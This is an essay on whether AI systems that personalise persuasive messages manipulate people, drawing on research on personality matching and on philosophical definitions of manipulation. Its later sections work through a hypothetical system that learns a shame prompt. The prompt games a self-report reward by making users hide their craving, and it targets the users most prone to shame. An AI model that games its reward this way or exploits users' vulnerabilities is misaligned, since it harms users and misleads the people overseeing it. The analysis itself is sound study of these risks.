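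Caffier and colleagues also describe a preprint in which personalised conversations with a chatbot led to larger donations. The comparison group had non-personalised conversations about an unrelated topic, so the extra donations may have come from talking about giving rather than from the personalisation.

Matz and colleagues cited earlier research in which tailored health messages changed the behaviour of patients and people at risk. A later test used AI-written messages to encourage exercise, matching them to whether people focus more on achieving good outcomes or on preventing bad ones, but the effect was small and not statistically significant.

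### Messages written by AI

The exercise appeals come from Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. Until recently, targeting was limited because people had to write a separate message for each type of person. The researchers had ChatGPT and an earlier model write the messages instead, with instructions as simple as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, they tested 33 matching effects, of which 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

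Matching worked most reliably for openness and extraversion, and not at all for agreeableness. Appeals for action on climate change were more persuasive when they matched some of the reader's moral values, such as fairness or loyalty. In the last study, ChatGPT wrote an ad for each participant based on their most distinctive trait. Those who first saw a personalised ad for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than those who first saw a generic one. The same method made no significant difference for trainers.

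Participants in these studies rated messages or said what they would pay, but nobody bought a trip or joined a campaign. The effects tended to be weaker on what people said they would pay than on their ratings. In a preregistered study where each person saw only one ad per topic, matching improved the ratings but not the amount people were willing to spend.

Several larger tests have been less favourable to personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues studied how conversations with AI change political opinions. They gave models information about each person's demographics or initial views, and tried both instructions and additional training to make the models use it. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that personalisation had a small effect compared with the model's size, how its developers had trained it, or its rhetorical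 strategy. Earlier work by Hackenburg and Margetts had also cast doubt on the value of political microtargeting. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a more favourable experiment, in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, but adds that other large studies found little benefit from microtargeting over strong generic prompts.

The choice of comparison probably explains some of the disagreement. The first two Facebook campaigns compared matched ads with mismatched ones, as did much of the 2024 research. A difference between them could mean that matching helps or that mismatching hurts, and the first charity experiment suggests that mismatching can hurt. Comparing a matched message with a good generic one is a harder test, and more relevant to a designer deciding whether to profile users. Another reason for the disagreement is that people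 may rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds, which is why *Sensed but Not Told* treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes.

There is also still little research on AI and personality. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation. On present evidence, a craving-reducing system would probably gain little from knowing that a user is extraverted if it could already write a good message for everyone. This weakens the case for profiling people for their own good. The evidence is much less relevant to the lonely user, because most of these studies matched messages to stable traits or demographics and tested them on people who had agreed to read them, rather than waiting for a moment when someone would find it hard to refuse.

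### Does a matched savings goal exploit anyone?

Suppose a savings app tells an adventurous user to save for a trip and a family-oriented user to save for a child's school costs. Each message picks a goal the user may care about, as a good financial adviser would after asking a few questions. If the parent would agree on reflection that the school costs are a good reason to save, the message has given them a reason and hasn't played on a weakness.

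But a personality trait doesn't show that a user has a particular reason to act. The app may know only that people with similar scores tend to care about their families, and this user may have quarrelled with theirs. The first of the 2023 savings studies avoided this problem by looking at goals people had declared for themselves. In the second, the fit depended on whether a suggested goal matched a trait. Such a match makes it more likely that the user cares about the goal, but only the user can confirm it.

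Even a reason someone cares about can be used to exploit them. The app could tell the devoted parent, "Good parents don't let their children down. Save $100 by Friday." This still appeals to the parent's love for their children, but it works through fear of failing them and leaves little room to consider whether the rent is due. A lender could use almost the same words to sell the parent a loan. Both messages exploit the parent's difficulty refusing anything presented as a test of that love. A message that said "If you can spare it after rent, $100 would cover a school trip" would appeal to the same love without relying on that difficulty.

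Matching a message to someone's personality doesn't by itself settle whether the message is manipulative. It can help an AI find a reason that matters to the user or a vulnerability to exploit, and a system trained only on results won't distinguish between the two. The savings app's good aim does make one difference, because its designers don't need to hide the cost of saving. They could test whether a message still works after the user has seen how much is left in the account until payday. If it doesn't, it was probably relying on something other than a good reason.

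### When nobody asked to be profiled

The volunteers who took the myPersonality tests got feedback on their personalities. The women who later saw the beauty ads may never have taken a test, and the researchers targeted them using what they had learned from other people. Matz and colleagues explained that they couldn't ask for individual consent because Facebook gave them only group totals. They also warned that an advertiser could use the same method to learn about individuals. If a company shows a link only to people whose Likes suggest introversion, anyone who clicks on it unknowingly reveals that they are probably introverted.

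Profiling people without their consent can violate their privacy without making every later message an exploitation of weakness. Suppose a friend reads your diary, learns that you have always wanted to see Japan, and persuades you to save for the trip. Your friend has wronged you by reading the diary, but seeing Japan is still a good reason to save, and you may be right to act on it. The same seems true of an app that infers a personality trait without permission and uses it to write a good savings message.

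Hiding the profile makes exploitation easier and harder to correct. A user who doesn't know about the profile can't tell the app that it has misjudged them, or ask it not to use information about their loneliness. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* calls it arguably manipulative to match messages to people's personalities for political aims without their awareness or control. That judgement rests partly on the matching being hidden, not only on exploitation. An app could get consent for the profile and still use it to frighten people, or infer a trait without consent and use it only to choose which of two honest reasons to give.

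A well-meaning designer may be able to tell people about the matching without making it much less effective. In one of the 2024 studies, Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the ads to suit different personalities, and found no significant change in the effect of matching. Research on political ads points the same way. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* tested ads matched to openness on British participants, who rated how persuasive they were. A follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that matched ads kept an advantage even when people were warned. These results make secrecy hard to justify on grounds of effectiveness, but they also mean that a warning alone won't protect people from someone who wants to exploit them.

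A more active safeguard is to show people what the system has inferred about them. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, researchers gave participants a short extraversion questionnaire and truthfully told them how they compared with 100 random people, to help them recognise ads aimed at their personality. An open system could likewise show users everything it had inferred about them and let them correct or delete it.

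For a savings goal, the system could also ask, "What would you like to save for?" instead of inferring the answer. It would learn more from the reply than from a Like for "Stargate". Loneliness is harder to ask about, especially at one in the morning, when the question might keep someone talking. The open system could ask at lunchtime what the user would want from it on a bad night, and the user might well answer that it should say nothing.

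## Whether a good aim stops an influence from being manipulation

The accounts so far define manipulation mainly by its means: what it adds to someone's thinking, what it hides, how hard it presses and which weaknesses it uses. A defender of the craving-reducing system could set all of that aside and argue from its aim:

1. Manipulation works against the interests of the person manipulated.
2. The craving-reducing system serves its users' interests.
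3. So the craving-reducing system does not manipulate its users.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The second is doubtful for some people, such as someone who stays close to a sister abroad by swapping funny videos with her at midnight. But if the user sleeps badly, regrets the binges and would be better off without the craving, the argument depends on the first premise. That premise has some appeal, because familiar cases of manipulation involve harm. Iago, a common example of a manipulator in philosophy, ruins Othello, and people who say "she manipulated me" rarely mean that she helped them.

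### Barnhill's definition

Anne Barnhill builds self-interest into her definition of manipulation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, manipulation is directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for them "in ways typically not in her self-interest", or in ways likely not to be in her self-interest in the present context. The condition that she falls short of ideals is close to Noggle's definition. The self-interest condition seems to exclude influence that makes her fall short in ways that benefit her.

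*Manipulation and Influence* (Dunstan, 2023) discusses at length Barnhill's example of a president who isn't trying hard enough to be re-elected. His adviser believes winning would be good for him. She knows that, as a Yale graduate, he feels competitive malice toward Princeton graduates, so she reminds him that his opponent went to Princeton. The malice is childish but useful to him, and Barnhill doesn't think the adviser has manipulated him.

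The disgust prompt also relies on a useful failing, since the exaggerated revulsion gets the user to bed. It can still count as manipulation under Barnhill's definition, which includes failings that are typically bad for people even when they do no harm on this occasion. Being revolted by harmless things is typically bad for people, but a defender could answer that being revolted by short videos at twenty to eleven at night typically does them good. Both descriptions fit the same feeling, and the definition gives no rule for choosing between them.

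Dunstan doubts that self-interest explains the president's case anyway. The adviser may think this sort of rivalry is acceptable in a man like him, in which case she isn't trying to give him an emotion she considers faulty. In Dunstan's variation on the case, the opponent never went to Princeton, but the adviser says he did. The president benefits as before and might thank her later, but she has lied to him to get him to campaign harder, and Dunstan counts this as manipulation.

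### Manipulating people for their own good

The clearest counterexamples to the first premise are cases of paternalistic manipulation, which is meant to benefit the person manipulated. In one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided for herself to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her, such as exaggerating how much her friends would despise her for returning, and she is safer as a result. Few people would condemn Irving, but many would think it better if he had found a way to help her without manipulating her. That thought would make no sense if the benefit to Tonya stopped the tactic from being manipulation.

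Tonya's situation resembles that of a user who has deleted the video app twice and is about to install it again. Cohen describes a less dramatic case. You can't decide between two options, and a friend who knows you well can see that you will end up choosing the first, which is also better by your own standards. The friend worries that this option will soon be gone, so they rush and prod you until you are anxious and irritated and shout that you'll take it. You have made no mistake and lost nothing, and your friend acted because they cared about you, but Cohen still calls this manipulation by pressure. He also thinks people manipulate themselves in their own interest, for example by setting an alarm clock ten minutes fast to create a false sense of urgency.

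The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with someone against their will on the grounds that they will be better off or protected from harm. The good motive is part of what makes the interference paternalistic, but it doesn't stop it from being interference.

Comparing well-meant lies shows more directly that people don't judge whether something is manipulation by its aim. Stokke's *Paternalistic Lying and Deception* describes a doctor who hides how ill a patient is, for fear of causing severe depression, and police officers who tell a widow that her husband died instantly when he died in great pain. Stokke finds it unclear that either lie manipulates anyone. But Stokke thinks another doctor arguably does manipulate a patient by saying they will almost certainly go blind without more exercise and sleep, knowing that the risk is minuscule.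 All of these people mean well. The most obvious difference is that the last lie is meant to get the patient to do something, whereas the others are mainly meant to spare someone pain. The craving-reducing system resembles the doctor who warns of blindness, because it sends its messages to change what users do and want.

In a 2022 survey of the field, Jongepier and Klenk add two general objections to defining manipulation by harm. The first is that coercion usually harms people's interests too, so harm can't distinguish manipulation from coercion. The second is that people can come to the same harm with or without being manipulated. Someone may spend hours at a slot machine because its design manipulated them, or because they misjudged the odds on their own. To tell these cases apart, we have to look at what led the person to keep playing.

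Jongepier and Klenk also mention a way to defend the first premise. An influence could be against someone's interests in itself even if the whole episode is good for them, perhaps because there were better ways to influence them. On this view, Irving protected Tonya's safety but damaged her interest in judging her friends accurately. The first premise then fits Tonya's case, but the second is false, because the disgust prompt also damages the user's interest in seeing the videos as they are. If "interests" means only things like sleep, health and safety, the second premise is plausible but Tonya's case refutes the first. The argument works only if a single meaning of "interests" makes both premises true, and neither of these does.

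### Definitions that include the verdict

The defender could instead define manipulation as wrongful influence other than coercion. On that definition, if the craving-reducing system does nothing wrong on balance, it isn't manipulating anyone, whatever techniques it uses. Philosophers call such definitions moralised. The philosopher Allen Wood gives the example of "murder", defined as wrongful homicide, so that killing someone in justified self-defence isn't murder.

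Wood argues against making wrongness part of the meaning of "manipulation". He thinks moral arguments should identify facts that give us reasons to condemn or approve of a situation, and a word that already contains the verdict can't do that. Jongepier and Klenk illustrate this with someone who asks what is wrong with social media and is told that it can be manipulative. The answer seems informative, but if "manipulative" only meant "influencing people wrongly", it would do little more than repeat that something is wrong. Wood also describes a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of having security guards drag the person out. We might admire the politician for this and still call it manipulation.

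A moralised definition would also make the defender's argument circular. We would have to settle whether the craving-reducing system's influence is wrong before we could say whether it manipulates its users, so the defender couldn't cite the absence of manipulation as evidence that the influence is acceptable. In practice, a company accused of manipulation could reject the charge by pointing to the good it does, without changing its notifications.

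A definition can carry some disapproval without going this far. "Kind" both describes and praises how someone behaves, and "manipulative" may similarly combine description and criticism. Jongepier and Klenk point out that manipulation could be bad by definition and still be permissible when it does enough good. Sunstein's idea that manipulation fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice, which also appears in *Defining Manipulation* (2025), combines description and criticism in this way. "Respect" is a moral word, but here it concerns how the influencer treats the other person's ability to choose. Someone can care deeply about a friend's health and have no respect for that ability.

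### Sincere but mistaken benefactors

Noggle judges an influence by the influencer's own ideals, so a good intention can sometimes rule out manipulation, as it did for the designer who sincerely thought the maggots were fair. Claudia Mills took a similar view in 1995, when she described manipulators as offering reasons they know are bad and disguising them as good ones.

Jason Hanna objects that this excuses too many people. His example, as Dunstan reports it, is a cult leader who recruits followers with the usual cult tactics and sincerely believes that these tactics help people see the truth and decide prudently whether to join. Hanna thinks the leader's sincerity is not enough to clear him of manipulation. Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which it matters whether the tactics actually make people's deliberation worse.

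Suppose a designer believes that watching half an hour of videos is shameful, and has the system send "Look what you've become" after every binge. If the shame is far out of proportion, Noggle's view implies that this designer is mistaken but not manipulating people, while Hanna's implies that the designer is manipulating them. Now suppose a cynical designer thinks the shame is absurd but effective, and sends the message to someone who should be ashamed because they promised to sit with a sick child and watched videos instead. This designer is manipulating the person on Noggle's view, but not on Hanna's.

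| | The shame is fitting | The shame is not fitting |
|---|---|---|
| **Designer thinks it is fitting** | Not manipulation on either view | Manipulation for Hanna only |
| **Designer thinks it is not fitting** | Manipulation for Noggle only | Manipulation on both views |

The comparison with lying supports Noggle's view, since a lie that turns out to be true is still a lie. Hanna's view better fits the concerns of the person being influenced, whose thinking is just as muddled whether or not the designer intended it. Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point, which may be why the disagreement persists.

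But the sincerity that matters to Noggle is believing that the feeling is fitting, not just that it will do the user good. A designer who thinks "nobody deserves to feel this ashamed, but it will get them to bed" means well but is still manipulating people on both views if the shame really is excessive. The same is true of the designers of the disgust prompt, because they know the picture exaggerates.

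Dunstan argues that some techniques can't be used with the right kind of sincerity. One is love bombing, in which members of a group show a newcomer exaggerated affection to win their trust. A cult leader who uses it may believe his doctrine, but he can't believe that his followers adore someone they met an hour ago. He is therefore trying to give the newcomer a false belief, even if he hopes it will lead to true ones. The message "I worry about you. Please put the phone down, for me" has the same problem if its designers don't believe the system can worry about anyone.

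Noggle's standard is also harder for outsiders to apply, because they can't see what a designer believes. Dunstan treats behaviour as evidence of belief. He imagines a television preacher who has predicted the end of the world for ten years and become rich while selling emergency rations and shelters. Nobody can prove that she doesn't believe her predictions, but she has acted exactly as a fraud would. A free app that reduces cravings would give less cause for suspicion than one that charges for each additional month.

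### The burning house

Buddhist literature has its own famous case of luring people away from their cravings. In the third chapter of the *Lotus Sutra*, one of the most influential scriptures in East Asian Buddhism, a rich man's house catches fire while his children are playing inside. He considers carrying them out, but there is only one narrow gate. He shouts that they will burn, but they don't know what fire is and keep playing. He knows what toys each child likes, so he tells them that carts drawn by goats, deer and oxen are waiting outside. They run out and ask for their carts, and he gives each child the same carriage, far grander than those he promised.

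The father considers force and tries reasoning with the children before he lures them with what each one desires. In the allegory, the house is the world of rebirth, burning with old age, sickness and death, and the children are people too absorbed in pleasure to notice. The three carts are separate religious paths that the Buddha had taught. The carriage is the single path to becoming a buddha, which he had always intended for everyone.

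The Buddha then asks his disciple Śāriputra whether the father was guilty of falsehood. Śāriputra says no, because the father saved the children's lives, which are worth more than any toy. He adds that the father would have been blameless even if he had given them no cart, because he had decided beforehand to use a device to get them out, and that he in fact gave them something better than he had promised. The Buddha agrees, and says that he himself is like the father.

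These reasons show that the father had a good purpose and that the children did well out of it, but not that what he said was true. Śāriputra seems to be using "falsehood" as a moralised term, so that an untruth told to save someone isn't one. The father may still have manipulated the children in a non-moralised sense. On Gorin's definition he did, because he led them to do the right thing for a reason (the carts) other than the one that moved him (the fire). On Noggle's, it depends on whether he believed his own description of the carts.

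In a harder case from a later chapter, a physician's sons have swallowed poison, and some are too confused to take the antidote. He goes abroad and sends back a messenger to say he is dead. Grief brings the sons to their senses, they take the antidote, and he returns. Here too the Buddha's listeners agree that nobody could accuse the physician of lying, although the message was untrue and worked by making his sons miserable.

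Such devices are called skilful means, a term that covers teaching or acting in whatever way suits the people one is trying to help. Modern scholars disagree about how far it extends. Michael Pye's *Skilful Means* (1978) treats it chiefly as the idea that Buddhist teachings are themselves provisional and that people should let go of them once they have served their purpose. On that reading, the parable is mostly about why the Buddha taught different things to different people, and it gives little guidance on tricking anyone. Damien Keown's *The Nature of Buddhist Ethics* (1992) distinguishes two kinds of skilful means. Ordinary practitioners can use the kind that stays within the moral precepts. The rule-breaking kind found in the scriptures belongs to buddhas and highly advanced bodhisattvas and isn't a model for others, so a software company would have trouble claiming the same exemption.

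Charles Goodman's 2011 article, *Paternalist Deception in the Lotus Sūtra*, takes the deception more literally. He notes that the people deceived in the parables can't look after themselves, because they are small children or out of their minds, whereas the sutra applies the lesson to ordinary adults. He explains this extension by the Mahāyāna view that ordinary people are so irrational that they are relevantly like the insane. Anyone who uses the parable to defend the craving-reducing system needs a similar view of its users. But most adults who watch videos at midnight can understand a sentence about lost sleep, so the system can still give them reasons, whereas the father had run out of reasons to give his children. Having no reasons left to give would, in any case, bear more on whether a lure was justified than on whether it was manipulation.

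### Manipulation as a matter of degree

All of these arguments assume that an influence either is manipulation or isn't. According to *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (Cohen, 2025), we call an influence manipulation when we see it as operating a person like a machine. As the details of an ordinary influence gradually change, people start to see it this way once it reaches a threshold. Cohen lists ten features that contribute to this impression. None is necessary, but an influence with more of them is closer to a typical case of manipulation. This makes manipulation what philosophers call a cluster concept.

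A good aim can matter on this view, because the ten features include the effect on the target and whether the influence is meant to benefit the influencer. The table scores the two covert systems on each feature from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong), for a user who wishes they watched fewer videos at night. The scores are illustrative, and the list itself has no numbers or weights.

| Feature | Engagement system | Craving-reducing system | Reason for the scores |
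|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to operate the person like a machine | 2 | 2 | Both send whatever gets the response |
| Strength of the intention | 2 | 2 | Both keep testing and adjusting |
| Getting into the person's head | 2 | 2 | Both predict moods and habits |
| Exploiting psychological vulnerability | 2 | 2 | Both wait until the user is tired |
| Bypassing or subverting rational control | 1 | 1 | The user can still ignore the message |
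| Lack of transparency | 1 | 2 | Both hide the timing, but most people can guess the engagement system's purpose |
| Unwanted effects on the person | 2 | 0 | The user regrets the binges and wants the craving gone |
| Done for the influencer's sake | 2 | 0 | Only the engagement system earns money from the response |
| Making the person a pawn in a larger plan | 1 | 2 | One wants another visit tonight, the other a different person in six months |
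| Departure from what people expect | 1 | 2 | People expect apps to attract them, not to put them off |
| **Total** | **16** | **15** | |

The "pawn" row can cover even a system designed to benefit its users, which may look unfair. In Cohen's example of what the row covers, Daphne will benefit if Gabby chooses option D, and Gabby has no preference between A and D. Daphne gives her good reasons to choose B, then to move from B to C, and finally from C to D. Each step is sensible, but Gabby never sees the plan. A system that makes the feed slightly duller every week treats its users in much the same way, although it does so for their benefit.

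The good aim lowers the craving-reducing system's score by four points, in the rows for unwanted effects and for who the influence is meant to benefit. But three other rows add three points back, because people don't expect this aim from an app and because the system pursues it through secrecy and long-term planning. If the app were well known for weakening cravings, and users understood that this would take months, those three rows might each fall to 1 and the total to 12. The system would then be clearly less manipulative than the engagement system, but the two would still share all of the first five features. The open system has the same good aim but also uses different means, so it would score close to zero in most rows.

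The result depends on what the user wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the relevant effects are unwanted ones, which are not always the same as harmful ones. If the user enjoys their midnight videos and doesn't want to lose the taste for them, the row for unwanted effects would be reversed. The engagement system would then score 14 and the craving-reducing system 17, even if its designers were right that the user would be healthier without the videos.

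The comparison also depends on how the features are weighted. If the two rows that the good aim improves counted double, the original totals would be 20 and 15, a much clearer win for the craving-reducing system. Cohen's view doesn't settle how to weigh the features or exactly where the threshold lies, since he thinks people recognise manipulation by perceiving it, and they may perceive the same message differently. Critics may find this unsatisfying in a theory of what manipulation is. But the view does explain how someone can sensibly call the craving-reducing system manipulative, though less so than the engagement-maximising one.

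A good aim could determine whether a borderline case counts as manipulation. The recall prompt, for example, contains only true statements. If a company that also sells sleeping pills sent it at 10:40, it might well look like manipulation. If an app with nothing to sell sent the same words at the same time to a user who wants to stop watching, they might pass as a helpful reminder. A good aim would do much less to excuse the disgust prompt, because it would distort the user's view of the videos whoever sent it.

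## Whose aim counts when an algorithm chooses the means

People tend to credit the craving-reducing system with a better aim than the engagement system, but a ranking program isn't a person with a plan, as Iago was. Its "aim" could mean what its designers hope to achieve, how the company that runs it earns money, the proxy it was trained to optimise, or what it has learned to do. A system's aim can be good in one of these senses and bad in another.

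### Four kinds of aim

The table gives a plausible version of each kind for the two systems.

| | Engagement system | Craving-reducing system |
|---|---|---|
| **Designers' purpose** | Helping friends keep in touch | Freeing users from cravings |
| **Source of revenue** | Advertising, which grows with time spent | A monthly subscription |
| **Proxy in training** | Replies and return visits | Users' nightly ratings of their craving |
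| **Learned behaviour** | Showing quarrels to people who can't resist replying | Sending whatever has lowered the ratings |

The first row shows that good intentions do little to distinguish the two kinds of AI, since someone who builds a social media feed may mean as well as someone who builds an app against craving. Revenue can also work against the designers' purpose. A user who has lost the craving will probably cancel the subscription, so the company earns most from people who feel they are improving but never finish. Managers could steer the app towards this outcome without planning to, simply by keeping whichever version has the fewest cancellations.

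Some companies build their revenue into their algorithms' calculations. "Manipulative machines", a chapter by Jessica Pepp and colleagues in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), describes how Facebook's advertising algorithm chooses ads. The algorithm weighs how likely the user is to engage with an ad, how much the advertiser has bid, and how much Facebook will earn if the user engages. The calculation does not include the purpose of the people who wrote the code.

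### A prompt that lowers the rating but not the craving

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the app asks users every night to rate their craving from 0 to 10, and the average is 7. The system can send either of two prompts, and its reward is 7 minus the rating users then give. The recall prompt reminds users how they felt after their last binge. It lowers their craving to 5, which they report honestly. The shame prompt reads "Most people have grown out of this by now. How strong was your craving tonight?" It makes everyone slightly tense and raises their craving to 7.5, but 60% of users are too ashamed to admit it and answer 3, while the rest answer truthfully.

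| | Recall prompt | Shame prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual craving afterwards** | 5 | 7.5 |
| **Average rating** | 5 | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 7.5 = 4.8 |
| **Reward** | 7 − 5 = 2 | 7 − 4.8 = 2.2 |

The system learns to send the shame prompt, although that prompt leaves users worse off than no prompt would. It can learn this just from a record of which message came before which rating, without any concept of shame.

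In general, the reward is the fall in craving plus the amount by which users understate their craving. If p is the probability that a user will be too ashamed to answer honestly, the shame prompt's average reward is 4.5p − 0.5, which exceeds the recall prompt's reward of 2 when p is above 5/9, or about 56%.

A system that chooses a prompt for each user can do more damage with fewer susceptible people. Suppose only 10% of users would hide their craving, but the system can identify them. It sends them the shame prompt, for a reward of 4 each, and sends everyone else the recall prompt. The average reward rises from 2 to 2.2, and the company's charts show craving falling from 5 to 4.8. But actual craving rises from 5 to 5.25, all of it among the people most prone to shame.

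The designers could make the ratings anonymous and compare large groups of users who received different prompts. If anonymity reduced the understatement from 4.5 points to 2, the shame prompt would earn at most 1.5 and the system would stop sending it. They could also count how often users pick up their phones, though the system might then learn to move people to their laptops instead.

An engagement system has a smaller gap between its purpose and the proxy it is trained on, because the clicks in its training data are much the same as the clicks the company wants. Craving is private, so designers who care about it have to rely on what people are willing to report. A system with a better purpose can therefore have a wider gap.

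### Manipulation that nobody intended

In this example nobody decided to shame anyone, so it may seem that nobody manipulated anyone either. The philosopher Marcia Baron points out that it would be odd to apologise for manipulating someone by saying you hadn't realised you were doing it. Fleur Jongepier and Klenk use her example to explain why most accounts of manipulation require a manipulator who can act intentionally.

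But Baron thinks people can manipulate without seeing what they do as manipulation. They must intend to get someone to do something, and their methods must show too little concern for that person as an agent. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) summarise this as having an aim and being reckless about the means. Designers who let a system send whatever lowers the ratings, and never look at what it sends, seem to fit the description. Their concern for users' health doesn't excuse them, because Baron means concern for people's ability to decide for themselves. A team that read samples of the messages, interviewed users and still missed the shame would be much less reckless. On Baron's view, then, the two systems' designers could be equally manipulative, or either could be worse, depending on how carefully they supervised the choice of means.

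Baron's account still needs a person with an intention. Pepp and colleagues ask whether a machine could manipulate people in its own right, without settling whether machines can have intentions. They start from definitions such as Barnhill's, which describe the influence and leave out the influencer's state of mind. Alone, these definitions cover too much. If Jane, who has a superstitious fear of cracks in the pavement, mistakes a thin streak of mud for one, the mud gives her a false belief and a pointless fear, but it doesn't manipulate her.

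They therefore add the condition that an influence is manipulation only if the behaviour producing it occurs partly because it tends to influence people in that way. The mud fails this condition, because its resemblance to a crack has nothing to do with the fact that cracks frighten Jane. By contrast, Kate Manne's character Joan sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. She doesn't consciously want to make them feel guilty, but their guilt is part of why she sends the presents, so she can be manipulating them.

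The same condition separates two uses of the shame prompt. Early in training, the system may pick the prompt at random, and the prompt then does not meet the condition, just as the mud does not. A month later, the system sends the same words because they have lowered the ratings of similar users, so the prompt meets the condition. The recall prompt meets it too, since the system also chooses that prompt for its effect. Whether either prompt is manipulative then depends on whether it gives people faulty beliefs or feelings, as the shame prompt does if the shame is excessive. The designers' purpose doesn't affect whether a prompt meets the condition or whether the beliefs and feelings it produces are faulty.

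Pepp and colleagues think it more promising to ask which concept of manipulation would be most useful than to insist on what the word already means. They argue that a concept that doesn't require intentions would help regulators, who could examine a system's effects and what sustains them instead of guessing at people's states of mind. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, goes further, arguing that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards on manipulation than we ordinarily apply to people. Baron resists part of this trend. She responds to Allen Wood's claim that advertising as an institution manipulates people by saying it would be better to blame advertisers.

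In another chapter of the book, Sven Nyholm takes a position in between. He thinks of manipulativeness as a vice, and doubts that present technologies have the kind of moral agency that vices require. But a machine can treat people in a manipulation-like way, just as a robot can look sad without feeling sad. It can also belong to a team of people and machines that manipulates someone. People design, monitor and update the machine and decide whether to keep using it, even if it runs for long periods without them.

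This fits the shame prompt well, since the designers chose the nightly ratings, the system found the message, and the company kept the system running. Treating them as a team also makes it harder for the company to blame the algorithm. But it doesn't tell us which member's aim to use when we compare two teams, for example if the designers want to help users and the managers want to keep them subscribing.

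### Indifference to reasons

Michael Klenk's account depends less on who belongs to the team. In his original version, someone manipulates you if they try to get you to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method shows you any reasons you have for it. He first called this careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024), he explains that he replaced "careless" with "indifferent" because "careless" suggested someone lazy, whereas manipulators often plan with great care and are indifferent only to whether they reveal reasons.

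The account can apply to software because a method of influence can have a function that nobody in particular intended. YouTube's "watch next" feature has the function of keeping people watching. It may offer an extremist video regardless of whether the video gives the viewer any reason to watch. Klenk counts this as manipulation whatever the designers intended. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of website owners who use software that tests several designs and automatically installs the winner. The owners want more sales and may never learn that the winning design tricks people.

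A craving-reducing system that learns only from ratings works in the same way. It would drop the recall prompt for the shame prompt as soon as the ratings favoured it, so the truth of the recall prompt doesn't explain why users receive it. By Klenk's test, the system is as indifferent as the engagement system, even if it benefits users. In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) notes that manipulation can benefit its target, because on his view it depends on why someone chose the means. He had earlier applied this view to policymakers who use nudges. They may care whether people have good reasons to eat salad, but they put the salad in front because that gets people to eat it, not because it shows anyone those reasons.

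Klenk also treats manipulation as a yes-or-no matter, although he thinks its wrongness comes in degrees. On his account, one indifferent message can't be less manipulative than another, so the craving-reducing system could manipulate people less only by sending fewer such messages.

A filter that allows only statements matching the user's log would keep the system truthful, but might not stop it from being indifferent. To check for indifference, Klenk suggests comparing what the system said with what it would have said to this user if its purpose had been to reveal reasons. A system that mentioned only the user's miserable mornings would fail this test.

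Klenk acknowledges that it is harder to say whose motives count. A company may have installed the filter partly out of respect for users and partly on legal advice. Klenk tentatively suggests that the motive to reveal reasons need not be the only one, but should be strong enough that the company would make the same choice in a range of other circumstances. If the managers would switch the filter off in a month when it made the ratings worse, for example, they didn't care much about revealing reasons.

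On this account, whether a message is manipulative depends only on the influencer, so one of two identical messages can be manipulative and the other not. In Klenk's example, an organisation uses videos to explain its algorithm to the public. It is manipulating people if it chose videos to win favour, but not if it chose them because they help people understand. Viewers see the same video either way, so outsiders would find this account as hard to apply as Noggle's.

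The account may also be too broad. Many candidates wear a suit to a job interview without considering whether it gives anyone a reason to hire them, yet Klenk agrees that this doesn't look like manipulation. He also worries that all generative AI might turn out to be manipulative by his criterion, which would make the criterion useless for telling acceptable systems from unacceptable ones. So the finding that both of our systems are indifferent counts less heavily against them.

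In a separate account, *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) argues that someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. On this view, Othello's jealousy would be just as manipulated if Iago turned out to be a cyborg. If the app wrongs a user by falsely telling them that most people have outgrown the habit, and the user hides their craving as a result, the user has been manipulated even if no person or machine counts as a manipulator. This moves the question from the system's aim to what it owes its users.

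### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Engineers need something they can measure. Carroll and colleagues describe incentives, intent, covertness and harm as four dimensions that a definition of manipulation by AI might use, though they don't offer a definition themselves. The shame prompt scores quite differently from one dimension to the next.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase its reward in training. To find incentives, researchers can draw a diagram of causes and effects and look for paths that run from the system's action, through some change in a person, to the reward. In our example there are two:

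message → craving → rating → reward

message → shame → rating → reward

The designers wanted the first path and created the second by accident. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, because the system may have too little data to discover it. Nor is an incentive necessary, since an untrained system could send a manipulative message by chance, though that message wouldn't count as manipulation on Pepp and colleagues' condition. The length of time over which the system adds up rewards also matters. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender can't make someone addicted in one step, but could do so over many. A craving-reducing system that maximises its total reward over six months could shame a user in the first week and be rewarded for low craving ratings for the rest of that time.

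In their sense, a system has intent only if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that this implies nothing about a machine's moral status and doesn't relieve designers of responsibility. They discuss a definition by Henry Ashton that has four parts: the system could have acted otherwise, it can observe whether the result occurs, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it. By this definition, a sophisticated version of our system could intend a low rating. But it couldn't intend the effect we most object to, that users hide their craving, because it can't observe hidden craving.

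Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking them is an unreliable way to measure it, because they can be wrong about how software works, and the question itself may lead them to agree that the app has changed them. With the shame prompt, the designers could be as unaware as the users of how the system was trying to change people.

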